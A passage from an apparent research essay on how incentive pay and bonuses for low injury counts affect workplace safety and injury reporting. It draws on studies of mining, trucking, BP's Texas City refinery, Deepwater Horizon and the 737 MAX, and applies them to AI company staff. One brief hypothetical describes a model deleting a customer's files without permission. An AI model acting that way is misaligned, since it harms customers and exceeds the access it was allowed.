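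Another comparison by Bender and colleagues makes it more likely that pay changed behaviour. Piece rates should have a larger effect on manual workers who can set their own pace and choose the order of their tasks, because they have more freedom to respond. Among these workers, piece rates were associated with an 8.1-point higher risk of injury, compared with 4.2 points among manual workers without that freedom.

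The survey still can't show how much of the gap comes from the kind of people who take piece-rate jobs. These jobs may attract risk-takers, who would raise the injury rate, but they may also attract skilled workers who can work fast without getting hurt, who would lower it. Workers reported their own injuries, so employers could not leave any out. However, the survey covered only people still at work, so it missed anyone who had died or stopped working because of an accident. If piece rates cause more of the worst accidents, the survey understates the harm.

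Following the same workers over time deals with much of the problem of who chooses which job. Artz and Heywood (2015), in *Performance Pay and Workplace Injury*, did this using the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a general survey of one generation of Americans. They compared each worker's risk of injury under different kinds of pay, and then repeated the comparison only for time spent with the same employer. Manual workers faced a substantially higher risk of injury when they moved to piece rates or bonuses. Neither a worker's lasting taste for risk nor a generally dangerous employer can explain this. But people may change tasks when their pay changes, or an employer may introduce a bonus during a rush of orders that would have caused more accidents anyway. Because they relied on a general survey, Artz and Heywood couldn't observe conditions on the shop floor as an inspector would.

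Comparisons of whole workplaces show a similar pattern. In *Performance pay and work-related health problems*, DeVaro and Heywood (2017) used data on British workplaces from 2004 and 2011 and found more bone, muscle and joint ailments where employers used individual performance pay. These ailments probably come more from strain than from broken safety rules, so they are weaker evidence of carelessness.

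Bender and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Sundström-Frisk of a rare move away from piece rates, in which Swedish loggers switched to hourly pay. The study found significantly higher accident rates under piece rates. When pay changes for a whole workforce, risk-takers have less opportunity to choose one kind of pay over another, but anything else that changed in forestry over the same years could also have affected accidents.

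Bender and colleagues describe two smaller studies. Toupin and colleagues recorded the heart rates of Canadian tree cutters and found that they worked much harder on the easier plots, where they could earn money quickly. In a five-year medical study of an Indian fertiliser plant, Saha and colleagues found that piece-rate workers had more accidents, and worse ones, than similar workers on time rates.

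### Truck drivers' pay and crashes

Truck crashes are harder to hide than sprained backs. They are also closer to the harm that a faulty AI model might do, because they can kill people who had no part in the driver's decision. American firms often pay long-distance drivers by the mile, which is a piece rate. Monaco and Williams found that drivers on hourly wages were less likely to have accidents or break safety rules, even after allowing for training, the vehicle and the miles driven. *Truck Driver Compensation and Crash Risk*, a study from Virginia Tech, compared each driver who had crashed with up to five who had not. It found that crash rates differed significantly between methods of pay, after allowing for the date of the crash and the driver's experience.

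The best-known trucking study, *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety* (Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer, 2006), is about how much drivers earn. It covers a large American firm that raised drivers' wages by an average of 39.1 per cent in February 1997. Among drivers who worked there both before and after the raise, crashes fell, even after allowing for their growing experience. Drivers also became less likely to leave.

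Belzer and Quinlan, in *The economics of occupational health and safety*, identify the firm as J.B. Hunt and report that its crash rate fell by more than half. That figure includes the effect of a switch from recruiting beginners to recruiting experienced drivers. The comparison of drivers who stayed is therefore better evidence about pay, though they may differ from those who left. The company still paid by the mile, so crashes fell under a more generous piece rate. This is hard to explain if a stronger reward for output always makes people less careful.

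Belzer and Quinlan argue that drivers work until they have earned enough to pay their bills, so a tired driver on a low rate takes another load that she could afford to refuse if the rate were higher. Unpaid waiting adds to the pressure, because drivers can make up the lost earnings only by driving more. Belzer and Quinlan report that American long-distance drivers work about 20 to 25 hours a week without pay, much of it spent waiting to load or unload. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general estimated that crash rates are 6.2 per cent higher when a delay runs 15 minutes beyond the customary two hours.

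Later work on the level of pay has found smaller or mixed effects. Belzer and Quinlan describe a study by Ryley and Belzer that associated 10 per cent higher pay with 2 per cent fewer crashes. The estimate is rough because Ryley and Belzer used typical local pay for truck drivers in place of each company's actual pay. *Compensation and crash incidence*, which covers American firms that carry full loads between states, links better benefits to fewer crashes. Higher pay per mile was associated with more crashes at some firms and fewer at others, depending on the firm's starting pay. Belzer, an author of much of this research, supports higher pay for drivers. A committee of the US National Academies examined the issue in 2024 but lacked the data to confirm that low pay causes the industry's safety problems.

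The trucking evidence therefore suggests that pay by the mile and poverty are separate reasons for drivers to keep going, though people often confuse them. A large raise can reduce the pressure from poverty without changing the incentive from pay by the mile.

### Pressure from above

Workers may also cut corners because their employer needs more output, whether or not anyone has promised them a bonus. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines, using changes in world metal prices that no single mine could control. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially. Charles and colleagues attribute this to the cost of lost production, since an hour spent on safety costs a mine more when its metal is worth more. Changes that gave mines more cash without making extra production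 more valuable reduced injuries, presumably because mines could then afford to spend more on safety.

World prices change for reasons unrelated to any one mine's safety record, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than most surveys offer. But it doesn't isolate the role of pay. Some of the miners may have had production bonuses, which could have been one way high prices led to injuries.

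Listed companies face a similar pressure when financial analysts forecast their profits. Missing a forecast by even a cent can make the share price fall sharply, so managers have a strong reason to avoid it. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), a summary of their research, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel report that injury rates were about 12 per cent higher at companies that had just met or narrowly beaten their forecasts than at other companies.

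The study used injury records that American workplaces had sent to the federal safety regulator between 2002 and 2011. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the sample contained 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces. When a company had beaten earnings expectations by no more than two cents a share, about 1 employee in 24 at a typical workplace had a recorded injury in a year, compared with 1 in 27 elsewhere.

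Caskey and Ozel found signs of two causes. Among companies that had only just met their forecasts, injuries were higher at those with higher output per worker and at those that had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, where workers have more power to object, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

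Narrowly meeting a forecast is only an indirect sign of pressure, since some companies do so by luck. Others try hard to meet it and fail, and Caskey and Ozel's method counts them in the comparison group. Both errors probably make the difference in injuries look smaller than it is. Under-reporting could do the same, because a company willing to make its accounts look better may also be willing to leave injuries out of its records. A general rise in demand could increase both profits and accidents, but that would not easily explain why injuries were highest at companies that only just met their forecasts, rather than at those that beat them easily.

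*When Companies Scramble to Meet Earnings Targets, Who Pays the Price?*, from the Foster School of Business, describes a study by Carnahan, Rabier and McVay that *The Accounting Review* has conditionally accepted. They compared workplaces belonging to the same company, in the same state, industry and year. When the company was under pressure to meet a forecast, inspectors and regulators were more likely to find safety violations or unpaid wages at workplaces with more non-white frontline staff. The likelihood was 18 per cent above the baseline where a quarter of these staff were non-white, and 54 per cent above where 60 per cent were. McVay says that some of these workers know the rules but can't risk refusing an instruction or speaking up. The figures include only detected violations, so they depend partly on where the authorities look.

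Attention from investors is sometimes associated with safer work. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, and a stronger effect when the analysts are based nearby. Managers of these companies were also more likely to discuss safety when they presented their results. Analysts may therefore discourage carelessness by asking questions, even if their forecasts also encourage it by setting a target. UCLA Anderson Review also mentions research from 2020 in which companies became safer in the two years after private-equity firms bought them and took them off the stock market. The companies no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet, but their new owners also had a reason to want a clean safety record because they planned to sell.

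### Incentives that did no harm

Some studies of incentive pay find no increase in accidents. Goodman (1987), in *Determining The Effect Of Incentive Programs On The Occurrence Of Accidents*, examined bonus plans in American underground coal mines and concluded that the usual plan had no major effect on safety or productivity. Goodman attributed the lack of effect on productivity partly to poor design and the way mines introduced the plans. The study is good evidence that a bonus plan can leave behaviour unchanged, but it provides little evidence on whether accidents rise when a bonus is large or clear enough to make miners work faster.

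Mining records can also omit accidents, which could hide a real effect of production bonuses. E&MJ's *Why miners report or do not report safety relevant information* quotes a miner who said that injuries, including a broken leg, had occurred on one shift during a period of more than 500 days that was officially injury-free. That mine paid a bonus for low injury counts, which gives workers a reason to conceal accidents. A mine that paid both production bonuses and low-injury bonuses could have more accidents and fewer reports of them.

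*Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* (2025) reports that injury rates fell when companies gave stock options to ordinary employees, which is evidence against the view that all incentive pay damages safety. An option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so it becomes valuable if the share price rises. The study used a change in American accounting rules that required companies to record options as an expense. It attributes the fall in injuries to employees staying longer and cooperating more. The effect was larger in companies where employees changed jobs more readily, and where it was easier to leave the work to others.

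The researchers also considered whether injury figures were lower only because employees with options had become less willing to report unsafe conditions to the authorities, and they ruled this out. That offers some reassurance that equity doesn't keep employees silent, though the finding concerns hazards that could injure the employees and their colleagues.

Options may work differently for executives. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are CEOs Encouraged to Take Too Much Risk?* (2020) describes a study that used the same accounting change and found that workplace misconduct became less frequent and less severe afterwards. The researchers concluded that options encourage chief executives to take risks at their employees' expense. Because the change affected options for executives and ordinary staff at the same time, each study has to separate the effect of one group's options from the other's. The two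 studies also measured different outcomes. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a conference paper, found more injuries where managers' bonuses depended more strongly on performance, but fewer where managers' wealth rose and fell more with the share price. The second finding may differ from that of the chief executive study partly because option holders gain when the share price rises but can't lose more than the option is worth, while shareholders bear the whole of a fall.

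### What applies to engineers at desks

Most of these figures don't apply to AI companies because they measure injuries to the people doing the work. Caskey and Ozel left financial companies out of their sample because desk workers are rarely injured. The small effect of piece rates that Bender and colleagues found among non-manual workers is equally uninformative, since a salesman on commission can mislead customers without injuring himself. Part of the effect in logging and factories also comes from physical exhaustion and fast machines, which have no close equivalent in evaluation work.

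An evaluator who decides that a late change to the model doesn't justify repeating a long test is making a choice similar to skipping the slow check in Brandhorst and Kluge's study. The students in that study also worked at computers, and the accident they risked was an explosion in a simulated plant. The evaluator may have more freedom than they did, because much of her job is deciding what to test. If she is like the European workers who could organise their own tasks, her pay could influence her more than it would someone who follows a fixed procedure, though no one has tested this.

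The trucking results are harder to apply to engineers at frontier AI companies, who are unlikely to skip a test because they can't pay their bills. The financial pressure that a raise relieved at J.B. Hunt is probably weak among them. High pay could even work against safety, because engineers may avoid arguing about a release date to protect their jobs, whereas drivers protect theirs by avoiding crashes.

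Research on pollution comes closest to the harm that AI companies might do, because pollution affects people outside the company. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study by Thomas and colleagues, which found that American companies released 15 per cent more toxic substances when they only just met or beat their forecasts than when they missed or beat them by a wide margin. These companies were saving money or time by polluting more. A promised launch date could put an AI company under the same kind of pressure. If it does, abolishing engineers' individual bonuses would not remove that pressure, because their managers would still have a date to meet.

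## What happens when staff are paid for a low accident count?

If production bonuses lead workers to neglect safety, an obvious remedy is to pay them for safety as well. Employers can't easily observe how careful people are, so many count injuries instead. The usual measure is the recordable injury rate, the number of such injuries per 200,000 hours of work, or roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. In the United States, employers must record an injury if the worker loses consciousness, misses work, moves to lighter duties or needs more than first aid. A typical plan pays everyone in a crew, site or company if the rate stays below a target, or if a set period passes without an injury.

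*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a US Government Accountability Office report to Congress, estimated that 22 per cent of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates. Among manufacturers with 250 or more workers, the figure was 45 per cent.

### One report costs everyone money

Suppose each member of a 40-person crew earns $100 in any month without a recordable injury. In *Safety Incentives*, Goodrum and Gangwar (2004) found an average of 4.2 recordable injuries per 200,000 hours at American construction firms with safety incentives. At that rate, the crew has about an 87 per cent chance of an injury-free month. A worker who takes enough extra care to halve her risk raises that chance by only about 0.15 percentage points, which is worth 15 cents a month to her. Hiding a sprained wrist saves her $100 and her colleagues a total of $3,900.

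The bonus therefore gives her a much stronger reason to hide an injury than to avoid one. It also gives 39 other people a reason to want her to keep quiet. Several experts GAO interviewed expected under-reporting to be worst when the reward goes to a team, as it does here, and when the reward is large and the injury is minor or easy to hide. A badly injured worker has strong reasons to report, because she needs treatment and perhaps compensation.

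### What people in hazardous industries describe

*Rewarding safety performance* (Chadwick-Jones, 2022) describes interviews with senior leaders from 27 companies in oil and gas, oilfield services, aviation and nuclear power. Leaders from 26 of the companies described harmful effects of bonuses for safety results, particularly under-reporting. About 85 per cent of the oil and gas companies in the sample used such bonuses, compared with about 20 per cent of those in aviation and nuclear power.

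Senior leaders had little reason to invent faults in their own industry's pay plans. But a leader would count towards the 26 whether they had seen one hidden injury or hundreds, so the figure doesn't measure how many injuries go unreported. The researchers also began the project because of concerns about these bonuses, which may have influenced what they asked.

The second set of interviews took place at a multinational energy company where part of the annual bonus depended on the recordable injury rate and part on leaks of hazardous material. *Safety Science* published the results in a paper with the same title as Chadwick-Jones's article. The researchers interviewed 48 employees from every level of the company and sorted their answers by theme. Many thought the bonus could make people less likely to report incidents and more likely to reclassify them as less serious. Reclassifying also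 took up time and money that the company could have spent on safety.

Nearly all of these staff thought the bonus had no tangible effect on safety itself. They didn't understand how their own work affected the calculation, and the result depended on thousands of people at other sites. Some said they already had a better reason than money to keep people safe.

A bonus too remote to make anyone more careful could still influence reporting. One possible reason is that being careful involves many small acts with no visible effect on the company's figures, while classifying an injury is a single decision that changes the count immediately. The managers who make that decision may also feel more responsible for the figures than injured workers do. The interviews can't confirm this, because the researchers collected perceptions and didn't compare injury records with medical ones.

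American coal miners have given more direct accounts. The miner who described a hidden broken leg worked at one of five underground mines that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) assessed between 2009 and 2012. Peters and Kosmoski, two NIOSH researchers, report that four of the five mines gave miners money or goods if nobody reported an injury during a set period. Only one mine systematically rewarded miners for preventing accidents. Another miner knew of someone who hid an injury because the whole shift would have been angry about losing the bonus.

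One mine offered two equal bonuses for moving its longwall equipment, the heavy machinery that cuts coal along a wide face. The first was for finishing within a set number of days, and the second was for finishing without an injury that kept anyone off work. The second was presumably meant to keep miners from rushing to earn the first, but a crew could collect both by hurrying and hiding its injuries. One miner said that anyone who reported an injury during the move "would be ostracized", and another doubted that management had ever expected to pay the safety bonus.

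NIOSH also surveyed 1,356 miners at the five mines. Only 45.7 per cent agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation for raising concerns, and about half believed they could openly challenge management's decisions. These answers suggest that many miners had reasons other than the bonus to keep quiet. The survey had no comparison group of mines without bonuses, so it can't separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of those other reasons.

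### Attempts to measure under-reporting

GAO reviewed 26 American studies of workplace safety from 2001 to 2011 and found only two that had tested whether incentive programmes affect injury reporting. Neither found any effect, but this evidence is limited. One study covered programmes that reward safe behaviour, so a worker could report an injury without losing anything. The other did cover rewards for low injury counts, but it relied on nurses in two states to say how often people in their workplaces reported injuries.

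Better studies are hard to do because researchers rarely have access to the medical records they need to identify workers who were hurt and didn't report it. GAO did find one study of a different consequence of reporting, at a large retail chain that tested workers for drugs after accidents. The researchers found signs that the testing discouraged reports of minor injuries that were easy to hide. This makes it more plausible that the prospect of losing a bonus would also discourage reports, but a worker who fails a drug test could lose her job as well.

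Under-reporting is also common for other reasons. Peters and Kosmoski cite research suggesting that government databases miss about 60 per cent of injuries, and list possible causes including fear of retaliation and the belief that an injury is too minor to mention. GAO concluded that how an employer manages safety affects reporting more than any single programme does. Three of the four studies it found on the question linked a good safety culture, with open communication and no fear of blame, to more reporting.

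The evidence that these bonuses cause silence is therefore mostly testimony. It is consistent across industries and comes from both managers and workers, and the financial motive is clear. Nobody has reliably measured the size of the effect.

### Evidence in favour of the bonuses

Many employees at the energy company supported including safety in the bonus, although they doubted that it prevented accidents. They thought it signalled that safety mattered alongside profit and production. Removing safety from a bonus plan that still rewards output could send the opposite message. While phasing out the policy, the company at first removed only the recordable injury rate and kept the measure of leaks. It also continued to give small immediate rewards, from a thank-you to shopping vouchers, for conduct that reflected its values, including safety.

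The signal may not require much money. For *Practices, preferences, and understandings of rewarding to improve safety in high-risk industries*, Houette and Mueller-Hirth (2022) interviewed 41 people at eight sites run by an oil and gas contractor in Oman, Malaysia and Mexico. Workers valued symbolic recognition and signs that the company cared about them. Migrant workers in the Middle East particularly liked certificates, which could help them get their next job.

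Goodrum and Gangwar's survey of 165 American construction firms is the main statistical evidence of a benefit. Firms with safety incentives had 1.45 lost-time injuries per 200,000 hours in 2001, compared with 4.99 at firms without them. Between 1999 and 2001, the lost-time rate fell at firms with incentives and rose at the others. Both differences were statistically significant. The difference in the rate of all recordable injuries was much smaller (4.20 with incentives and 5.46 without) and could have been due to chance.

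An incentive programme could produce this pattern by changing what happens after an injury. An employer can keep an injury from counting as lost-time by having the worker sit in an office, as happened at the NIOSH mine. But if that fully explained the pattern, firms with incentives should have had more injuries that led to restricted work, and they appeared to have fewer. Firm size is a more serious problem, because firms with incentives averaged $101 million of work a year, compared with $21 million for the others, and larger firms may have better training and equipment as well as bonus plans.

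The survey also allows a rough test for hidden injuries, because some of the incentive programmes rewarded low injury counts and others rewarded safe behaviour. If rewarding low counts led to much more hiding, the firms that did so should have recorded lower injury rates. They recorded slightly higher rates, 5.06 against 4.06, but each group had fewer than 30 firms, so the difference means little.

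Goodrum and Gangwar also surveyed 252 construction workers at six firms with incentives. About 71 per cent saw no disadvantage, and only 4.2 per cent of answers mentioned that incentives led to more accidents going unreported. The workers answered anonymously, but their employers handed out the questionnaires, so some may have been reluctant to admit that people hid injuries. According to GAO, a later paper by the same researchers found that the reductions in injuries were short-lived. GAO also describes a 2002 study by Hinze in which rewards for low injury counts had no effect on injury rates, while rewards for safe behaviour, such as reporting hazards, reduced them.

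### When does a safety bonus break the law?

Hidden injuries also mislead the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, which uses employers' injury records to decide which sites to inspect. OSHA's rule *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2016) prohibited employers from retaliating against workers for reporting injuries. *Show Me the Money!* (2019), a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that OSHA also discussed penalising employers whose incentive programmes discouraged reporting.

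Two years later, OSHA (2018) adopted a more lenient reading in a memorandum to its regional offices. Under this reading, an employer who withholds a safety bonus breaks the rule only if the purpose is to penalise someone for reporting an injury (AIHA, *OSHA Clarifies Its Position on Incentive Programs and Drug Testing*, 2018). Employers could keep paying for low injury rates if they took "adequate precautions" to make workers feel free to report. According to Fisher Phillips, OSHA did not define these precautions but warned that a statement encouraging reports might not be enough.

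American miners have separate protection under the Mine Act, which prohibits employers from interfering with their right to report injuries and hazards. The main case on bonuses is *Secretary of Labor v. Monongalia County Coal Co* (2016), known as Greathouse after one of the miners' representatives who complained. In that case, a judge at the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission considered bonus plans at six underground coal mines owned by Murray Energy.

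The plans mainly rewarded production. Miners on a production crew could earn a bonus of $50 to $250 a shift, depending on how much coal the crew produced. If an accident incapacitated one of them during the shift, the whole crew lost that shift's bonus. A serious safety citation from a government inspector cost every crew on the affected section a day's bonus. Certain orders to withdraw miners from an area cost the crews responsible a week's bonuses, or up to $1,250 for a miner working five shifts. Miners who accompanied an inspector, as the law entitled them to do, received only a tenth of the production crews' bonus.

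Union representatives testified that miners had become less willing to report injuries and hazards. One miner who had hurt his shoulder kept quiet because he "didn't want to take money off of everybody". The head of the union at one mine said he received three times as many calls about miners leaving without reporting an accident.

In another incident, a crew earned its bonus after failing to spread rock dust, which prevents coal dust from exploding. The next crew reported the failure, and the first crew lost its bonus under a clause that penalized neglect of safety. The second crew also lost its bonus, because reporting and fixing the problem took time away from production.

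The Murray executive who designed the plans testified that he had set the bonuses high enough to motivate miners but too low to tempt them into danger. He had also based each bonus on a single shift, so that a miner who stopped to fix a hazard could still earn one the next day. After the union objected to the injury clause, he narrowed it. When he checked the records later, he saw no clear change in safety and couldn't tell whether production had improved.

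The judge ruled that the plans were unlawful whatever their purpose, because they would discourage a reasonable miner from using her rights and the company had not shown a benefit that outweighed this. She ordered Murray to end the plans at the three mines that still had them and imposed a $25,000 penalty for each of the six mines. When the company appealed, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission split two to two over whether the law requires proof of a motive, which left the judge's ruling in force (*Secretary of Labor v. Monongalia County Coal Company*, June 2018). Murray took the case to a federal appeals court but dropped it in January 2020, according to the commission's *Commission Decisions On Appeal* (2025), so that court never ruled on the plans.

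The testimony was one-sided, since all six witnesses against the plans held union or safety committee posts and the union had opposed the plans from the start. But Murray called no miners to contradict them. The production bonus also gave miners a reason to avoid delays, so the case can't show how much silence the injury clause alone would have caused.

The disagreement about motive matters because employers don't intend much of the silence that incentive pay causes. Under OSHA's 2018 reading, an employer who sincerely wants fewer injuries has a good defence even if the bonus makes workers hide them. The judge in Greathouse looked at the plan's effect instead, so good intentions were not enough.

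### Why a low injury rate can hide a major hazard

Even an accurate injury count is a poor guide to major hazards, which are rare but catastrophic events such as refinery explosions. Most recorded injuries are falls, strains and cuts. A site can prevent many of these with better gloves and handrails while a pipe full of flammable liquid corrodes. The Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005, paid bonuses for low injury rates.

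Counting the disasters themselves doesn't solve the problem, because they are too rare. Suppose a plant has a 1 per cent chance of exploding in any year, and neglect raises it to 2 per cent. The chance of a year without an explosion falls only from 99 to 98 per cent, so staff would almost always earn a bonus for avoiding explosions either way. It would take about 300 years without an explosion to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly risk was below 1 per cent.

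A company can instead count smaller events that may lead to a disaster, as the energy company did with leaks of hazardous material. Leaks are more closely related to explosions than sprained wrists are, and they happen often enough to track. But a bonus for having few leaks still rewards people for not reporting them.

### A bonus for few AI incidents

None of these studies covered an AI company, so any parallel is an inference. Suppose a frontier AI company paid its staff a bonus for having few serious incidents, such as a model deleting a customer's files without permission. Staff would have a reason to make models safer, but also a reason to describe a deletion as a misunderstood instruction rather than an incident. Reclassifying incidents would probably be easier than reclassifying injuries, because AI companies have no agreed definition of an incident comparable to the legal definition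 of a recordable injury.

A low count could also mean that nobody had looked for flaws. If a model has 20 serious flaws and the company's tests find a quarter of them, the company records five. If better tests find half, it records ten, although the model hasn't changed. A bonus for a low count would penalise the team that improved the tests. Mines have less of this problem because an injury such as a broken leg is obvious without a test.

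A bonus for passing safety evaluations on time would have a similar effect. If the evaluator who rewrote her tests four days before release reported the result, her whole team could lose the bonus. She would be in much the same position as the second crew at the Murray mine, which lost money for reporting a hazard that others had left behind.

She would have one advantage over the miners because test results and records of what a model did usually last longer than a hidden sprain, so someone outside the team could check them later.

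## Did pay plans contribute to well-known disasters?

Investigators of a major disaster can often establish how a company handled warnings, including who knew of the danger and what they did about it, because they can read internal emails and question managers. Injury statistics contain little of this information. Investigators gathered this kind of evidence after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. The evidence that pay contributed is strongest for Texas City.

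### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators starting up a unit at the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The control system showed about 8 feet of liquid in the tower when there were 158. The liquid escaped through a stack that had no flare to burn it off, and exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), half of the bonus at BP's refinery depended on costs and a tenth on safety. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. BP's version of this rate left out deaths, so the deaths of three workers in 2004 could not raise it. Performance contracts also affected managers' pay. These gave most weight to financial results and cost cutting, and usually less than 20 per cent to health, safety and the environment. Neither scheme rewarded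 process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions.

BP's managers had plenty of warning. A 2002 study found "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" after more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years. A follow-up report blamed the refinery's poor condition on a decade of maintenance cuts. It also described a culture in which people accepted the cuts and did not raise concerns when equipment became unsafe.

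In March 2004 a pipe burst and caused a $30 million fire. Staff had found the pipe wearing thin during a maintenance shutdown, but BP restarted the unit without repairing the pipe. BP's investigators concluded that "the incentives used in this workplace may encourage hiding mistakes". Later that year the refinery hired the Telos Group, a consultancy, to survey 1,080 employees and interview 112. Telos reported that the refinery recognised and rewarded production and staying within budget before anything else. The refinery's safety plan for 2005, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

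All of these people wrote before the explosion, so hindsight can't explain their criticism of the refinery's incentives. But neither the BP team nor Telos measured how much the incentives had changed anyone's behaviour.

Managers never learned of some of the danger. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range the instrument could measure. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't check the computer records. According to the 2005 safety plan, staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences.

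The most serious warnings reached senior people. The refinery's manager accepted the Telos findings. When BP's refining executives proposed cutting the 2005 capital budget by 25 per cent, he argued that this was too much, and they restored less than half of the money they had planned to cut. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the executives had also considered intervening further at Texas City but decided not to because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". He also praised them for safety efforts that had persuaded a senior executive to raise everyone's bonus.

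BP's use of the injury rate therefore did harm in two ways. It directed rewards towards preventing minor injuries, and it led executives to believe that the refinery was becoming safer. Abolishing the bonus would not have fixed the second problem if BP had kept judging the refinery by the same figure.

The most direct evidence about pay is the completion rate for repairs and other follow-up work required after staff found a process safety problem. The rate fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager said it had fallen since 2003, when BP removed it from the bonus formula. The multitask model predicts such a fall when an employer stops paying for one task and continues paying for others. However, this evidence comes from one site over two years, and budget pressure could also have left staff with less time and money for the work.

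Telos also found a problem with the timing of rewards. Managers paid close attention to individual injuries because these counted for or against them while they were in charge, whereas neglected equipment might not fail until someone else had the job.

The Chemical Safety Board listed four organisational causes of the explosion. One was a lack of focus on major hazards, which the Board said included measuring and rewarding personal safety rather than process safety at BP. The others were failure to report and learn from problems, weak leadership and oversight, and poorly assessed changes to the organisation. The Board did not estimate how much pay contributed. BP said it disagreed with parts of the report but did not elaborate (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

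A second inquiry covered all five of BP's American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) also concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for good process safety. The panel was instructed not to look for the causes of the Texas City explosion. It interviewed more than 700 people and heard that financial and production goals seemed to motivate supervisors more than safety did. But it could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to cut costs, and it saw no sign that anyone had acted in bad faith.

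Their survey also suggests that pay was only part of the explanation. At the Cherry Point refinery in Washington state, 95 per cent of employees in jobs related to process safety thought the culture encouraged people to raise concerns, compared with 72 per cent at Texas City and 67 per cent at Toledo. Only 47 per cent at Texas City thought their colleagues bothered to report minor incidents, compared with 77 per cent at Cherry Point.

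BP used performance contracts throughout the company, so the contracts alone can't easily explain these differences. Baker and colleagues attributed Cherry Point's strengths to its small size, its stable, close-knit workforce, and managers who treated employees and contractors as equals. Their survey came after the explosion, which may have changed the answers at Texas City, but their interviews suggested that the culture there had been even worse before. Individual managers could also resist. When BP ordered its refineries to cut costs by 25 per cent in 1999, the head of one refinery considered the target unsafe and refused to meet it in full, while Texas City nearly met it.

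### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean, was working on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when the well blew out on 20 April 2010. The rig exploded, killing 11 people, nine of whom worked for Transocean. Transocean later told its shareholders that, by its own statistics, 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history".

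The US securities regulator asked the company to explain this statement and the bonuses that went with it. Transocean (2011) replied that it calculated executive bonuses by giving half the weight to a measure of cash flow and a quarter to safety. The rest depended on the cost of new rigs and the introduction of a computer system.

Transocean's safety score had two equal parts. The first was the recordable injury rate. Unlike BP's rate, it included deaths, but it counted a death the same as any injury that needed more than first aid. Nine deaths therefore had little effect on the rate, which covered a worldwide workforce. The rate was 0.74 against a target of 0.73, which earned 95 per cent of the target payment.

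The second part was supposed to reflect how serious each incident could have been. An incident that might have required first aid scored 1 point, and one that might have killed someone scored 30. The scale had no higher score for an incident that could kill a whole crew. The managers responsible for a rig assigned its scores, although the company reviewed them. Transocean beat its target on this measure and earned 135 per cent of the target payment. On average, the formula would have paid executives 115 per cent of their target safety bonus for the year of the blowout.

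The board's pay committee overrode the formula. On the chief executive's recommendation, it paid nothing for the injury rate because of the deaths, which cut the safety payment to 67.4 per cent of target. The chief executive's own safety payment still came to about $150,000, as his target bonus equalled his $900,000 salary. After widespread press coverage, the senior executives said they would donate their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families (Dittrick, *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*).

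These payments came after the blowout, so they can't have caused it, but they show that a bonus formula can count a disaster year as a good year for safety. The 2010 plan itself covered the whole year, including the period before the blowout, and gave cash flow twice the weight of safety. The 2009 plan had penalised executives separately for revenue lost when rigs were out of service. Transocean dropped that measure in 2010 because the cash flow measure already included its effect. Executives therefore had some financial reason to dislike delays, but this doesn't establish that pay influenced the decisions made on the rig.

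Transocean's executives also had a strong reason to prevent deaths. The pay committee had cancelled their safety payments for 2008 because of fatalities, and it cancelled their entire bonus for 2009 after deaths in four parts of the world. These penalties didn't prevent the blowout. One case can't prove that such penalties are useless, but managers can't learn from them which of many small risks will lead to more deaths.

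BP was in charge of the well, so its own incentives may have mattered more. In 2003, individual performance contracts were one of the foundations of BP's management system across the company, including its oil-drilling division. But the Chemical Safety Board described that system three years before the blowout, so its account can't establish what BP's drilling managers stood to gain from finishing the Macondo well quickly or cheaply. The evidence that pay contributed is therefore much weaker for the blowout than for Texas City.

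### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators linked both crashes to MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. The House Transportation Committee published its *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft in September 2020. The report's investigators worked for the committee's Democratic majority, so it was not a technical accident inquiry like the one at Texas City.

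The House Transportation Committee found that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to rush the 737 MAX programme, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing could also sell the MAX more easily if regulators did not require simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737, because airlines would save money. The committee examined how Boeing resisted simulator training and pressured airlines that wanted it.

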